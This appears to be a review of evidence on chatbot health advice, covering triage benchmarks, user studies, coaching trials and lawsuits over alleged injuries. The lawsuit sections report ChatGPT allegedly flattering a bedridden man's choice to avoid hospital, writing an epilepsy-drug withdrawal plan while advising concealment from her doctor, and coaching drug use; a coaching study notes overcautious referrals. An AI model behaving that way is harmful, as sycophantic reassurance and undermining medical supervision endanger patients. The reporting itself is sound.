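Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia. They left out the 16 variations and instead varied the format of the message and the reply. The message was either the original or a rewrite in a patient's own words, and the model replied either with a letter for one of the four levels or in ordinary prose.

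| Wording of the message | Form of the reply | Within the accepted range, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 vignettes, so the later models were not much better overall. The emergency results varied far more with the format. The 50% in the last row is weak support for the Mount Sinai figure, because every reply counted as under-triage in that row advised the patient to be seen the same day. The four-level scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the AI models that graded the prose replies put "today" in the less urgent category.

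For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical reply told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies considered this kind of advice safe. It is good advice for someone who has a meter and reads the whole reply, but less safe for someone who remembers only "be seen today".

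In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25. Two Claude models got every answer right in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that claim after the fuller replication. They now conclude that the format changes the measured error rate, sometimes greatly and in either direction.

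The correct answer for asthma is itself disputed, because the reviewing physician did not agree that those patients needed an emergency department immediately. Three other doctors, working from guidelines, had concluded that they did, and for the patient with rising carbon dioxide the guidelines seem safer to follow. The disagreement is easier to understand for the version that gave only symptoms, which the six models usually under-triaged in every format.

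The replication gives more reason to worry about anchoring. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variations of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for all eight messages that didn't include someone else's comment, but for only one of the eight that did. GPT-5.2 recommended it for all 16. Each variation ran only once, but a drop from eight to one is hard to dismiss as chance. The original study had found no such effect in clear emergencies like this one.

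### Newer models and other conditions

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer chatbots on patients' questions about breathing and lung problems, with 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The rate was 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. ChatGPT-5.5 identified all the warning signs in 88% of its answers to high-risk cases, compared with 68% for Grok 4.1.

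These rates are much lower than 52%, though the cases were different and the high-risk group had only 50 answers per model. Someone using Grok in this test was nearly three times as likely to get dangerously relaxed advice as someone using ChatGPT, and could not have known this from an individual answer.

Results in other specialties vary in the same way. *Large language models for late-life depression* found under-triage in 10% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time. They recognised emergencies well but more often confused home-care cases with routine appointments. But half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

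For comparison, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to about 17%. The studies it covered defined under-triage differently, and none reported a serious injury caused by the tools. The newer chatbots' results mostly fall within or slightly above that range.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help users spot wrong advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings, of which 95.6% were "high". The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette.

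### Links to companies selling treatments

A chatbot can also mislead users through the sources it links to. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes research led by health sciences professor Jeremy Snyder and published in *Connections Digital Health & AI*. The researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and similar ones about autism and cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and examined the 5,025 links in the answers.

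For-profit companies selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%. The for-profit share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. A single ranking of "safe" chatbots would be misleading, because Grok had the lowest for-profit share but did worst on the breathing questions.

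About a sixth of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics had written pages about stem cells to appear in more searches. If so, a business can get a chatbot to cite it by publishing a page about a treatment, whether or not it offers that treatment.

These figures count links, so they don't show how often the chatbots repeated a clinic's claims. A chatbot might link to a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven. But a link can still harm users by making a wrong answer look well supported, as sources sometimes did in the CORA study.

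### The strongest results

AI has outperformed physicians on some medical tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* on 22 October, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

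This took more than recalling textbook facts, because the system had to decide what to find out next. It is also evidence against the view that AI is inherently incapable of diagnosis.

OpenAI measures its chatbots with HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The criteria cover accuracy, communication, completeness and whether the reply directs the person to care when it should. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model released in September 2026, reports scores on a harder version called HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1%.

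A score of 63.4% reflects how well the replies met the physicians' criteria, adjusted for length, not the percentage of answers that were right. Because the score combines several qualities, a model can raise it by explaining things better while still missing some red flags.

OpenAI also compared its model with doctors in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to representative health conversations. Other physicians then reviewed 3,500 replies from doctors and models. They rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above the doctors' on every criterion, and found that the model less often missed red flags or failed to refer someone to care. The announcement does not mention the Mount Sinai vignettes.

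This is good evidence that the chatbots have improved since January, when ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, so quoting the 52% as a description of current products would be a mistake. But a model that writes better replies than a doctor can still miss an emergency that a user mentions in passing.

### Noticing danger in a conversation about something else

Every case in a diagnostic test is known to involve a disease, and MAI-DxO could order a test and get a result. A chatbot coaching someone for a half-marathon can't order tests, and most tired runners have nothing seriously wrong with them. The warning sign may be a few words in a long message about shoes. The chatbot needs to notice it, stop planning the next run and ask about the symptom.

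Triage vignettes are closer to this situation, but they also make clear that urgency is the issue, which a request for an easier training plan does not. The Mount Sinai messages began by asking for help in understanding "how urgently I should act", and Fraile Navarro and colleagues ended each of their rewritten messages with a question about whether and how soon the patient needed to be seen.

Serious problems are also much rarer in coaching than in a set of test cases, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 in every 10,000 coaching conversations contain a real red flag, and that a chatbot catches 95% of them but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other conversations. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also send 499 people to a doctor unnecessarily, so only about one warning in 27 would be justified. Users might soon ignore the warnings, but making the chatbot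 warn less often would probably cause it to miss more real cases. A chatbot can reduce this problem by asking a question before it raises the alarm, but single-message tests either prevent it from doing so or don't score the question.

None of these tests measures whether a chatbot detects danger during ordinary coaching. The 600 examples that Jörke and colleagues built for their exercise coach are the closest in subject, but they were meant to test one app's safety filters. Cheng, Kang and colleagues used long conversations, but these were about mental health from the start. Vignette tests also leave out the user, and accuracy tends to fall when members of the public type the messages.

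Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a scripted test with several turns the most important missing experiment in this research. For coaching, researchers could put the same remark about light-headedness into many conversations about running, early in some and late in others. They could pair each conversation with one that contains a harmless remark instead, such as a complaint about a blister. They would count how often the chatbot stops to ask about the light-headedness and how often it sends someone to a doctor about the blister.

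## What happens when members of the public use a chatbot for health decisions?

A vignette gives a chatbot all the relevant facts in one message, but real users have to work out which facts to type and then what to do about the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps in an Oxford-led randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February. People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. The same chatbots did far better when researchers gave them the cases directly.

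### The Oxford study

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each read up to two of ten invented scenarios and imagined themselves as the patient. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* mentions one about a headache after a night out drinking and another about a new mother who feels exhausted. The underlying conditions ranged from the common cold to gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. Each scenario also included details of the patient's life and medical history that were irrelevant to the problem, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

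Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers. Participants chose a level of care and named every condition they thought relevant, and they got credit if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list.

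| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot with a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chatbot alone: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, or a little under half of its answers. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions on the doctors' list. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, and all tended to underestimate how urgently care was needed.

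Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than identifying the condition, although people usually quote the fall from about 95% to about 34% in identifying conditions. If someone with a clot in the lung goes to hospital believing it is a chest infection, the doctors there can still find the clot. On their own, the chatbots chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who passed on every detail and followed the reply exactly would still have chosen the wrong level of care more than four times in ten.

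Bean and colleagues conclude on their website that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is fair for naming a condition, but too strong for deciding where to seek care, since chatbot users did about as well as the control group. Although they got no benefit from the chatbot, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions.

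### Where the information was lost

Two participants described the same scenario to GPT-4o. The scenario was a bleed around the brain, which can kill within hours. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The user left out an important fact, because a sudden, severe headache is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. But GPT-4o could have asked how the headache started. Even without that detail, it had enough information to recommend urgent care, because meningitis can cause the same three symptoms.

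Users often described their symptoms incompletely. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions that invite narrow answers, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

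The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single phrase that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling the Australian emergency number. Some users managed to redirect the conversation after such mistakes.

Users also missed correct suggestions in the chatbots' replies. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, roughly twice as often as participants named one afterwards. Each conversation produced an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because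 a shorter list has fewer chances to contain a correct answer. But participants clearly had trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, and one explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, and they did not reliably struggle with the same scenarios as people. This is a reason to be careful with other results from simulated users, including those from the mental health conversations in *The Slow Drift of Support* and the comparison of Google's three-agent coach with simpler designs.

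Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk. Participants did not have to be ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache knows how it started without looking for it in a text, and has much more reason to read the reply carefully. They may also be frightened, or hoping to hear that they can stay at home. It is hard to guess whether these differences would have made the results better or worse. The control group could also use the NHS website, so chatbots might compare better in a country without a similar free source.

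### Has the gap narrowed with newer chatbots?

The three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and chatbots tested without users have improved considerably since then. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but weren't sure that users would benefit. The most promising change is probably in how chatbots converse, because a chatbot that asks how a headache started doesn't depend on the user to mention it.

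In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described their real symptoms to a Google research chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. The chatbot was built on Gemini and was not a commercial product. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four had to ask for more information, two with standard questions from medical training and two with questions the model chose.

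The researchers asked participants at the start and two weeks after the conversation whether a clinician had given them a diagnosis, and 1,228 reported one. They counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The versions with standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. In a sample of 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone.

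A chatbot can therefore recover much of what users leave out by asking for it. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users understood or did, so their study can't show whether people still choose badly from the list. The scoring also relied on diagnoses reported by people who had seen a clinician. It would have missed anyone who had not yet seen one and stayed at home with a serious illness because the list reassured them.

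A chatbot's questions help only if users answer them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes another Google chatbot that asks users for context. In one early round of testing, its questions appeared in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any directly. Another thought they were "rhetorical questions". The researchers then moved the chatbot's answers into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation, and people began responding to them again.

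In their final experiment, 130 people with health questions of their own tried this questioning chatbot and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The unmodified model asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. Participants found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but showed no clear preference for which to use next time. Sayres and colleagues had told them not to act on the answers, so the experiment measured satisfaction rather than decisions.

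Training users may also help. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, but half first took short lessons on how to start, steer and end a consultation. Evaluators who didn't know who had taken the lessons judged from the conversations how aware people were of their health needs. The trained group scored 2.95 out of 5 and the untrained group 2.34, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The lessons helped people aged 40 and over about twice as much as younger people.

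Automated and human checks found no unsafe or invented content in the chatbot's replies in that trial. But both groups used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people were better off with it than without it. Li and colleagues explain that a comparison with ordinary care wasn't practical because primary care doctors were too scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* does include a group without a chatbot. In that trial, before seeing a specialist, patients used a chatbot on their own, used it with help from staff, or didn't use one. The main outcomes, which matter to a busy hospital, were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication between patient and doctor. Because the patients had already reached a doctor, the trial can't show whether a chatbot helps people decide when they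 need a doctor.

None of these trials repeated the Oxford design with a 2026 model, so nobody yet knows how much the gap has narrowed. It has probably narrowed for chatbots that interview the user. There is much less reason to think people have become better at choosing among the suggestions, because the newer studies barely measured this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the wider research, found the same weakness in studies of symptom chatbots, which mostly asked people what they intended to do instead of observing whether they sought care.

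### What people type in real conversations

Real questions to chatbots look even less like vignettes than the questions in the Oxford study did. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's rough first message and the tidy case in a test. The Duke University dataset of 11,000 health conversations gives some idea of the gap's size. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) built the dataset by filtering two public collections of chatbot conversations, which left 25,000 user messages. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to select and label the conversations and checked samples by hand.

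The messages averaged 24 tokens (word fragments), less than two lines of text, and 55% of the conversations ended after a single exchange. Many of these conversations must have been about simple factual questions that needed no follow-up. But when the question involved a symptom, a chatbot that asked for more detail would often have got no reply.

Users asked for information, most often about treatments or lifestyle, almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their own situation. Sometimes they gave important facts only later. One person asked how to lower a particular lab value, then mentioned that a clinician had already said the cause was genetic and nothing could be done about it. Any earlier advice from the chatbot would have answered the wrong question.

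Leading questions made up about 23% of messages asking about treatment, and about a third of conversations about treatment contained at least one. Paruchuri and colleagues counted a question as leading if it proposed an answer, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?", instead of asking what would work. Many were harmless because the drug was a reasonable choice. Two clinicians reviewed 75 leading questions, and each judged just over a third to be about an inappropriate treatment, such as a question about the dose of a herb that isn't an accepted remedy. Both clinicians put the same 18 questions (24%) in this group.

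By that stricter figure, and allowing for labelling errors, about one in 20 treatment messages invited the chatbot to endorse something inappropriate. This estimate is rough, but it would amount to a very large number of messages at the scale on which people now use chatbots. It doesn't show how often the chatbots agreed, because Paruchuri and colleagues mostly didn't analyse the replies, some of which came from models already years old. The users may also be unrepresentative, since they could have known their conversations would become public, and some were probably students or researchers.

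Following a chatbot's advice can also get people to a doctor sooner. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks through diaries of their care. One woman went for an ear examination after two chatbots stressed that her problem was serious and recommended having one immediately. A study this small can't show how often this happens. But case reports and lawsuits will tend to miss this benefit, because a patient who sees a doctor in time is unlikely to appear in them.

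### Does the coaching itself help?

Most people who ask a chatbot about exercise or sleep will never need it to spot an emergency, so the benefit to them depends on whether the coaching changes anything. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Bloom, the exercise app whose safety filters were described earlier. Jörke and colleagues gave 54 fairly inactive American adults one of two versions of the app for four weeks in 2025. Both versions had weekly plans, activity tracking, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as users completed their plans. Only one had Beebo, a GPT-4o coach that talked through goals, adjusted plans and wrote personal messages.

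Both groups became much more active. Across the whole study, people walked 1,680 more steps and exercised 13 more minutes a day than in the three months before it. These effects are moderate to large (0.75 and 0.60 standard deviations). The share of people meeting the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36% to 72%.

The chatbot made no clear difference to any of this. The estimated rise in daily steps was 692 smaller in the group with Beebo, although that group's activity held up slightly better from week to week. Neither difference was statistically significant. The share meeting the weekly target rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it, which, unlike the step count, seems to favour the chatbot. Jörke and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a modest effect, and that paid volunteers who own an Apple Watch probably improve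 more than ordinary users would.

Beebo may have changed how people felt about exercise. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their current activity was good for them rose by 1.2 points with Beebo and 0.8 without it. Their satisfaction with their activity rose by 1.4 points with Beebo and 1.0 without it. In interviews, people with Beebo talked about forgiving themselves for missed sessions and realising that gardening counted as exercise. These changes could matter over a year, but the study lasted a month and the researchers ran no significance tests on the survey answers.

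People in both groups mostly credited the plans, reminders and garden for keeping them active. None of those features needs an open-ended conversation, so an app could offer much of the benefit with little risk of drifting into diagnosis. Jörke and colleagues also cite meta-analyses showing that older, rule-based coaching chatbots increased physical activity. But participants with injuries or limited mobility particularly valued being able to explain their situation to Beebo and get a plan that fitted it. That would be hard to do with a fixed menu, and an unsuitable plan is also most dangerous for these people.

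The team tried to reduce that danger before the trial. Separate checks looked for problems such as a risk of injury, signs of an eating disorder and advice outside the coach's role, and another step rewrote any reply that failed. In tests on prepared examples, the same automated checks still flagged about 1% or fewer of the harmful replies after rewriting. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that presenting Beebo clearly as a coach helped users know what to expect when it declined to give medical advice.

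Beebo's caution annoyed some participants. One complained that it advised seeing a doctor whenever they mentioned feeling unwell, and another found it "overprotective" because it kept offering to make the plan easier. A coach that keeps lowering the target could reduce the benefit of coaching for someone who has been inactive for years.

Only 26 people used Beebo, far too few to establish that it is safe. Even if none of them was harmed, the true rate of harm over four weeks could be as high as about one user in nine. Jörke and colleagues call for a study with hundreds of people lasting several months to a year. Such a trial would show much more reliably whether the changes in attitude lead to more exercise, and it could also count injuries and symptoms for which the coach should have referred users to a doctor.

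## What injuries have been linked to following a chatbot's health advice?

None of the trials described so far followed enough people for long enough to count injuries. The public evidence of injury consists mostly of one medical case report, several lawsuits and the news coverage of them. Showing that a chatbot's advice injured someone requires evidence that the chatbot gave the advice, that the person acted on it and would not have done so otherwise, and that acting on it caused the injury. The known cases differ in which of these points they support well.

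### The man who replaced his table salt

The best-documented poisoning is the case with no record of what the chatbot wrote. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk of the University of Washington described it in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man came to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was medically stable at first but soon developed hallucinations and paranoia, and he tried to escape from the hospital (Dolan, 2025, *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice*).

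The man was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that he asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Doctors once gave bromide as a sedative. Chronic bromide poisoning, or bromism, is now rare, but in the early twentieth century doctors linked it to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions.

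The diagnosis is well supported, since the man's blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he recovered after treatment. ChatGPT's role is much less certain. The case report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, says he made the switch "after consultation with ChatGPT", but his conversation was not available to verify this. When an older version of ChatGPT was asked for the report what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why the information was wanted.

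This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't establish what he asked. Bromide is a correct answer to some questions about replacing chloride, for example in cleaning products. He may have asked about food and received dangerous advice, or asked a chemistry question and applied the answer to his diet. He may also have ignored a warning. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises headlines about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic journal article, which seems fair.

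OpenAI first responded by pointing to its terms. A spokesperson told Live Science (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*) that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that users should not rely on the output as their only source. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI also said in 2025 that its safety teams were working to reduce risks and train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

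The terms do little to address this case because, by his own account, the man wasn't asking ChatGPT to diagnose or treat anything. He wanted to change his diet, an ordinary subject for wellness coaching, and a chatbot that stayed strictly within coaching could have made the same mistake.

### Scott Winters and the blood clots

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The *Complaint*, which the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed for him with two partners, reproduces parts of his conversations with GPT-4o over nine months. It describes in unusual detail how the chatbot went from giving general information to managing his recovery, but his lawyers chose the excerpts and wrote the account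 of events.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, mostly for geography, politics and Bible study. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024, doctors diagnosed bacterial overgrowth in his small intestine and chronic prostatitis, a persistent inflammation of the prostate.

On 16 October 2024, he asked why the top of his thigh tended to go numb. ChatGPT listed several possible causes, explained when to get medical attention and told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. This general information, given with a disclaimer, is hard to fault.

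In February 2025 he asked whether certain results for prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate disease, were typical of his kind of prostatitis. ChatGPT answered that they were "not typically expected" and explained why. A result that doesn't fit a diagnosis is a good reason to go back to the doctor, but according to the complaint, ChatGPT instead asked whether the results were his own and whether he wanted a treatment plan that included lifestyle changes and medications.

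He accepted further offers of help and received a three-step plan for breaking what ChatGPT called his "gut-pelvic loop", with supplements, foods to avoid and ways to relax his pelvic floor. On 4 March ChatGPT gave him a dosing schedule for two supplements. By then, the coaching had become treatment advice, though for conditions doctors had already diagnosed. His lawyers say the disclaimers became rarer and eventually disappeared as his conversations grew longer.

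On 4 June 2025, ChatGPT went from coaching Winters to diagnosing him. He had a sudden dizzy spell at home and typed in his blood pressure readings. ChatGPT compared the sitting and standing figures, ruled out some conditions and identified others as more probable. When he asked about Parkinson's disease and a related disorder, it briefly mentioned a neurologist and then gave its own analysis.

Four days later he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to abandon the service. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. Once he was home, ChatGPT told him his symptoms would improve. He took leave from the church and spent most of his time in a recliner because moving around made him feel faint. ChatGPT wrote him a recovery plan and told him he was right to stay reclined.

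When he asked which medications might help with the dizziness, ChatGPT also told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It listed drugs that could help "with a skilled provider", then said that he could most likely recover without any and that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. Lying on the floor afterwards, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far away his recliner was. It gave him detailed instructions for scooting back, then told him to recline, drink, breathe and avoid food for about an hour. This is probably the clearest failure in the complaint. The emergency staff's assessment might have justified some reassurance on 8 June, but two days later he could not stand, and ChatGPT did not need a diagnosis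 to tell him to get help.

Over the following weeks, Winters kept raising doubts. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". When he admitted he was afraid, it answered, "Fear feels like wisdom right now". It recommended an antidepressant on 22 June and also approved combining it with a second drug, with little warning about side effects. Both drugs require a prescription in the United States, so a clinician was presumably involved at some point, and a jury would want to know how much that clinician knew.

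About two weeks before the emergency, ChatGPT told him he was "nowhere near the count or depth" of episodes that leads to being bedbound long term. His lawyers describe this as advice to stay at home until he had suffered at least eight to ten more episodes. The sentence they quote doesn't quite amount to that advice, so the rest of the exchange is needed to judge their description.

Hours before the emergency, Winters told ChatGPT that his groin was tender, which can be a sign of a clot in a deep vein. ChatGPT replied that it was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic floor. On the morning of 13 July he called 911 with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. Hospital staff found massive clots in both lungs (pulmonary embolism) and took him to intensive care. He survived but needed rehabilitation, and he says he lost his career and his home.

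The hospital notes may be better evidence than the chats, because clinicians wrote them before the lawsuit. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." The patient's occupational therapists also recorded that he had used unreliable information from ChatGPT.

The cause of the clots is unclear from the notes. Winters's doctors concluded that the embolism resulted from a lack of mobility, which would make the advice to stay in the recliner a direct cause. But they also thought that a series of smaller clots might have produced the symptoms that ChatGPT called dysautonomia. Winters seems to believe this too. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks.

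Six weeks before 13 July was 1 June, a week before ChatGPT began encouraging him to rest. If he is right, the advice didn't cause the first clots, but it could have made them worse by keeping him still, and it could have delayed the scan that would have found them. Delay alone could be a serious injury, but OpenAI's lawyers will presumably argue that delaying a diagnosis is different from causing the disease.

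Winters argues that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. According to CBS News's summary, OpenAI has publicly responded that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. That response does not address the replies Winters received when he asked whether he needed to go to hospital.

### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan of Seattle had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. She was having trouble with her memory and speech when she learned that her job was being eliminated. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), she feared these problems would make it hard to find new work, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose.

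Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT wrote her a schedule for coming off the drug completely and later sped it up. As the dose fell, she had seizures and other symptoms, which ChatGPT allegedly described as part of recovery. Her parents also allege that it once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. According to Law360, they claim this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

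Wan died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), meaning that a person with epilepsy died suddenly and doctors found no other explanation.

The chat logs provide some evidence beyond the family's account. The New York Times examined them and reported that Wan raised concerns about coming off the drug at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. Her repeated concerns suggest that she was not following the plan blindly. She kept asking for reassurance, and at any of those points a clear answer that she should call her doctor before reducing the drug further might have been enough.

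It was her idea to reduce the drug, and her reason was sensible. Memory and speech problems are worth raising with a neurologist, who might have changed the dose or tried another drug while watching for seizures. If ChatGPT did advise her to keep the plan from her doctor, it discouraged the medical supervision most likely to have protected her.

The medical link is plausible because stopping an anti-seizure drug can bring seizures back, and frequent convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor for SUDEP. But SUDEP also kills people who take their medicine as prescribed, and the medical examiner's finding does not show that the reduction caused her death. The family claims that the reduction contributed. The day after the filing, EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had tested the allegation.

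OpenAI's terms, which it cited in the bromide case, would apply more clearly here because changing an anti-seizure drug is plainly treatment. But that would help the company only if their disclaimer outweighs what the chatbot wrote in the conversation.

### Sam Nelson's overdose

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drug use, but that an updated model began coaching him on how to use drugs in 2024.

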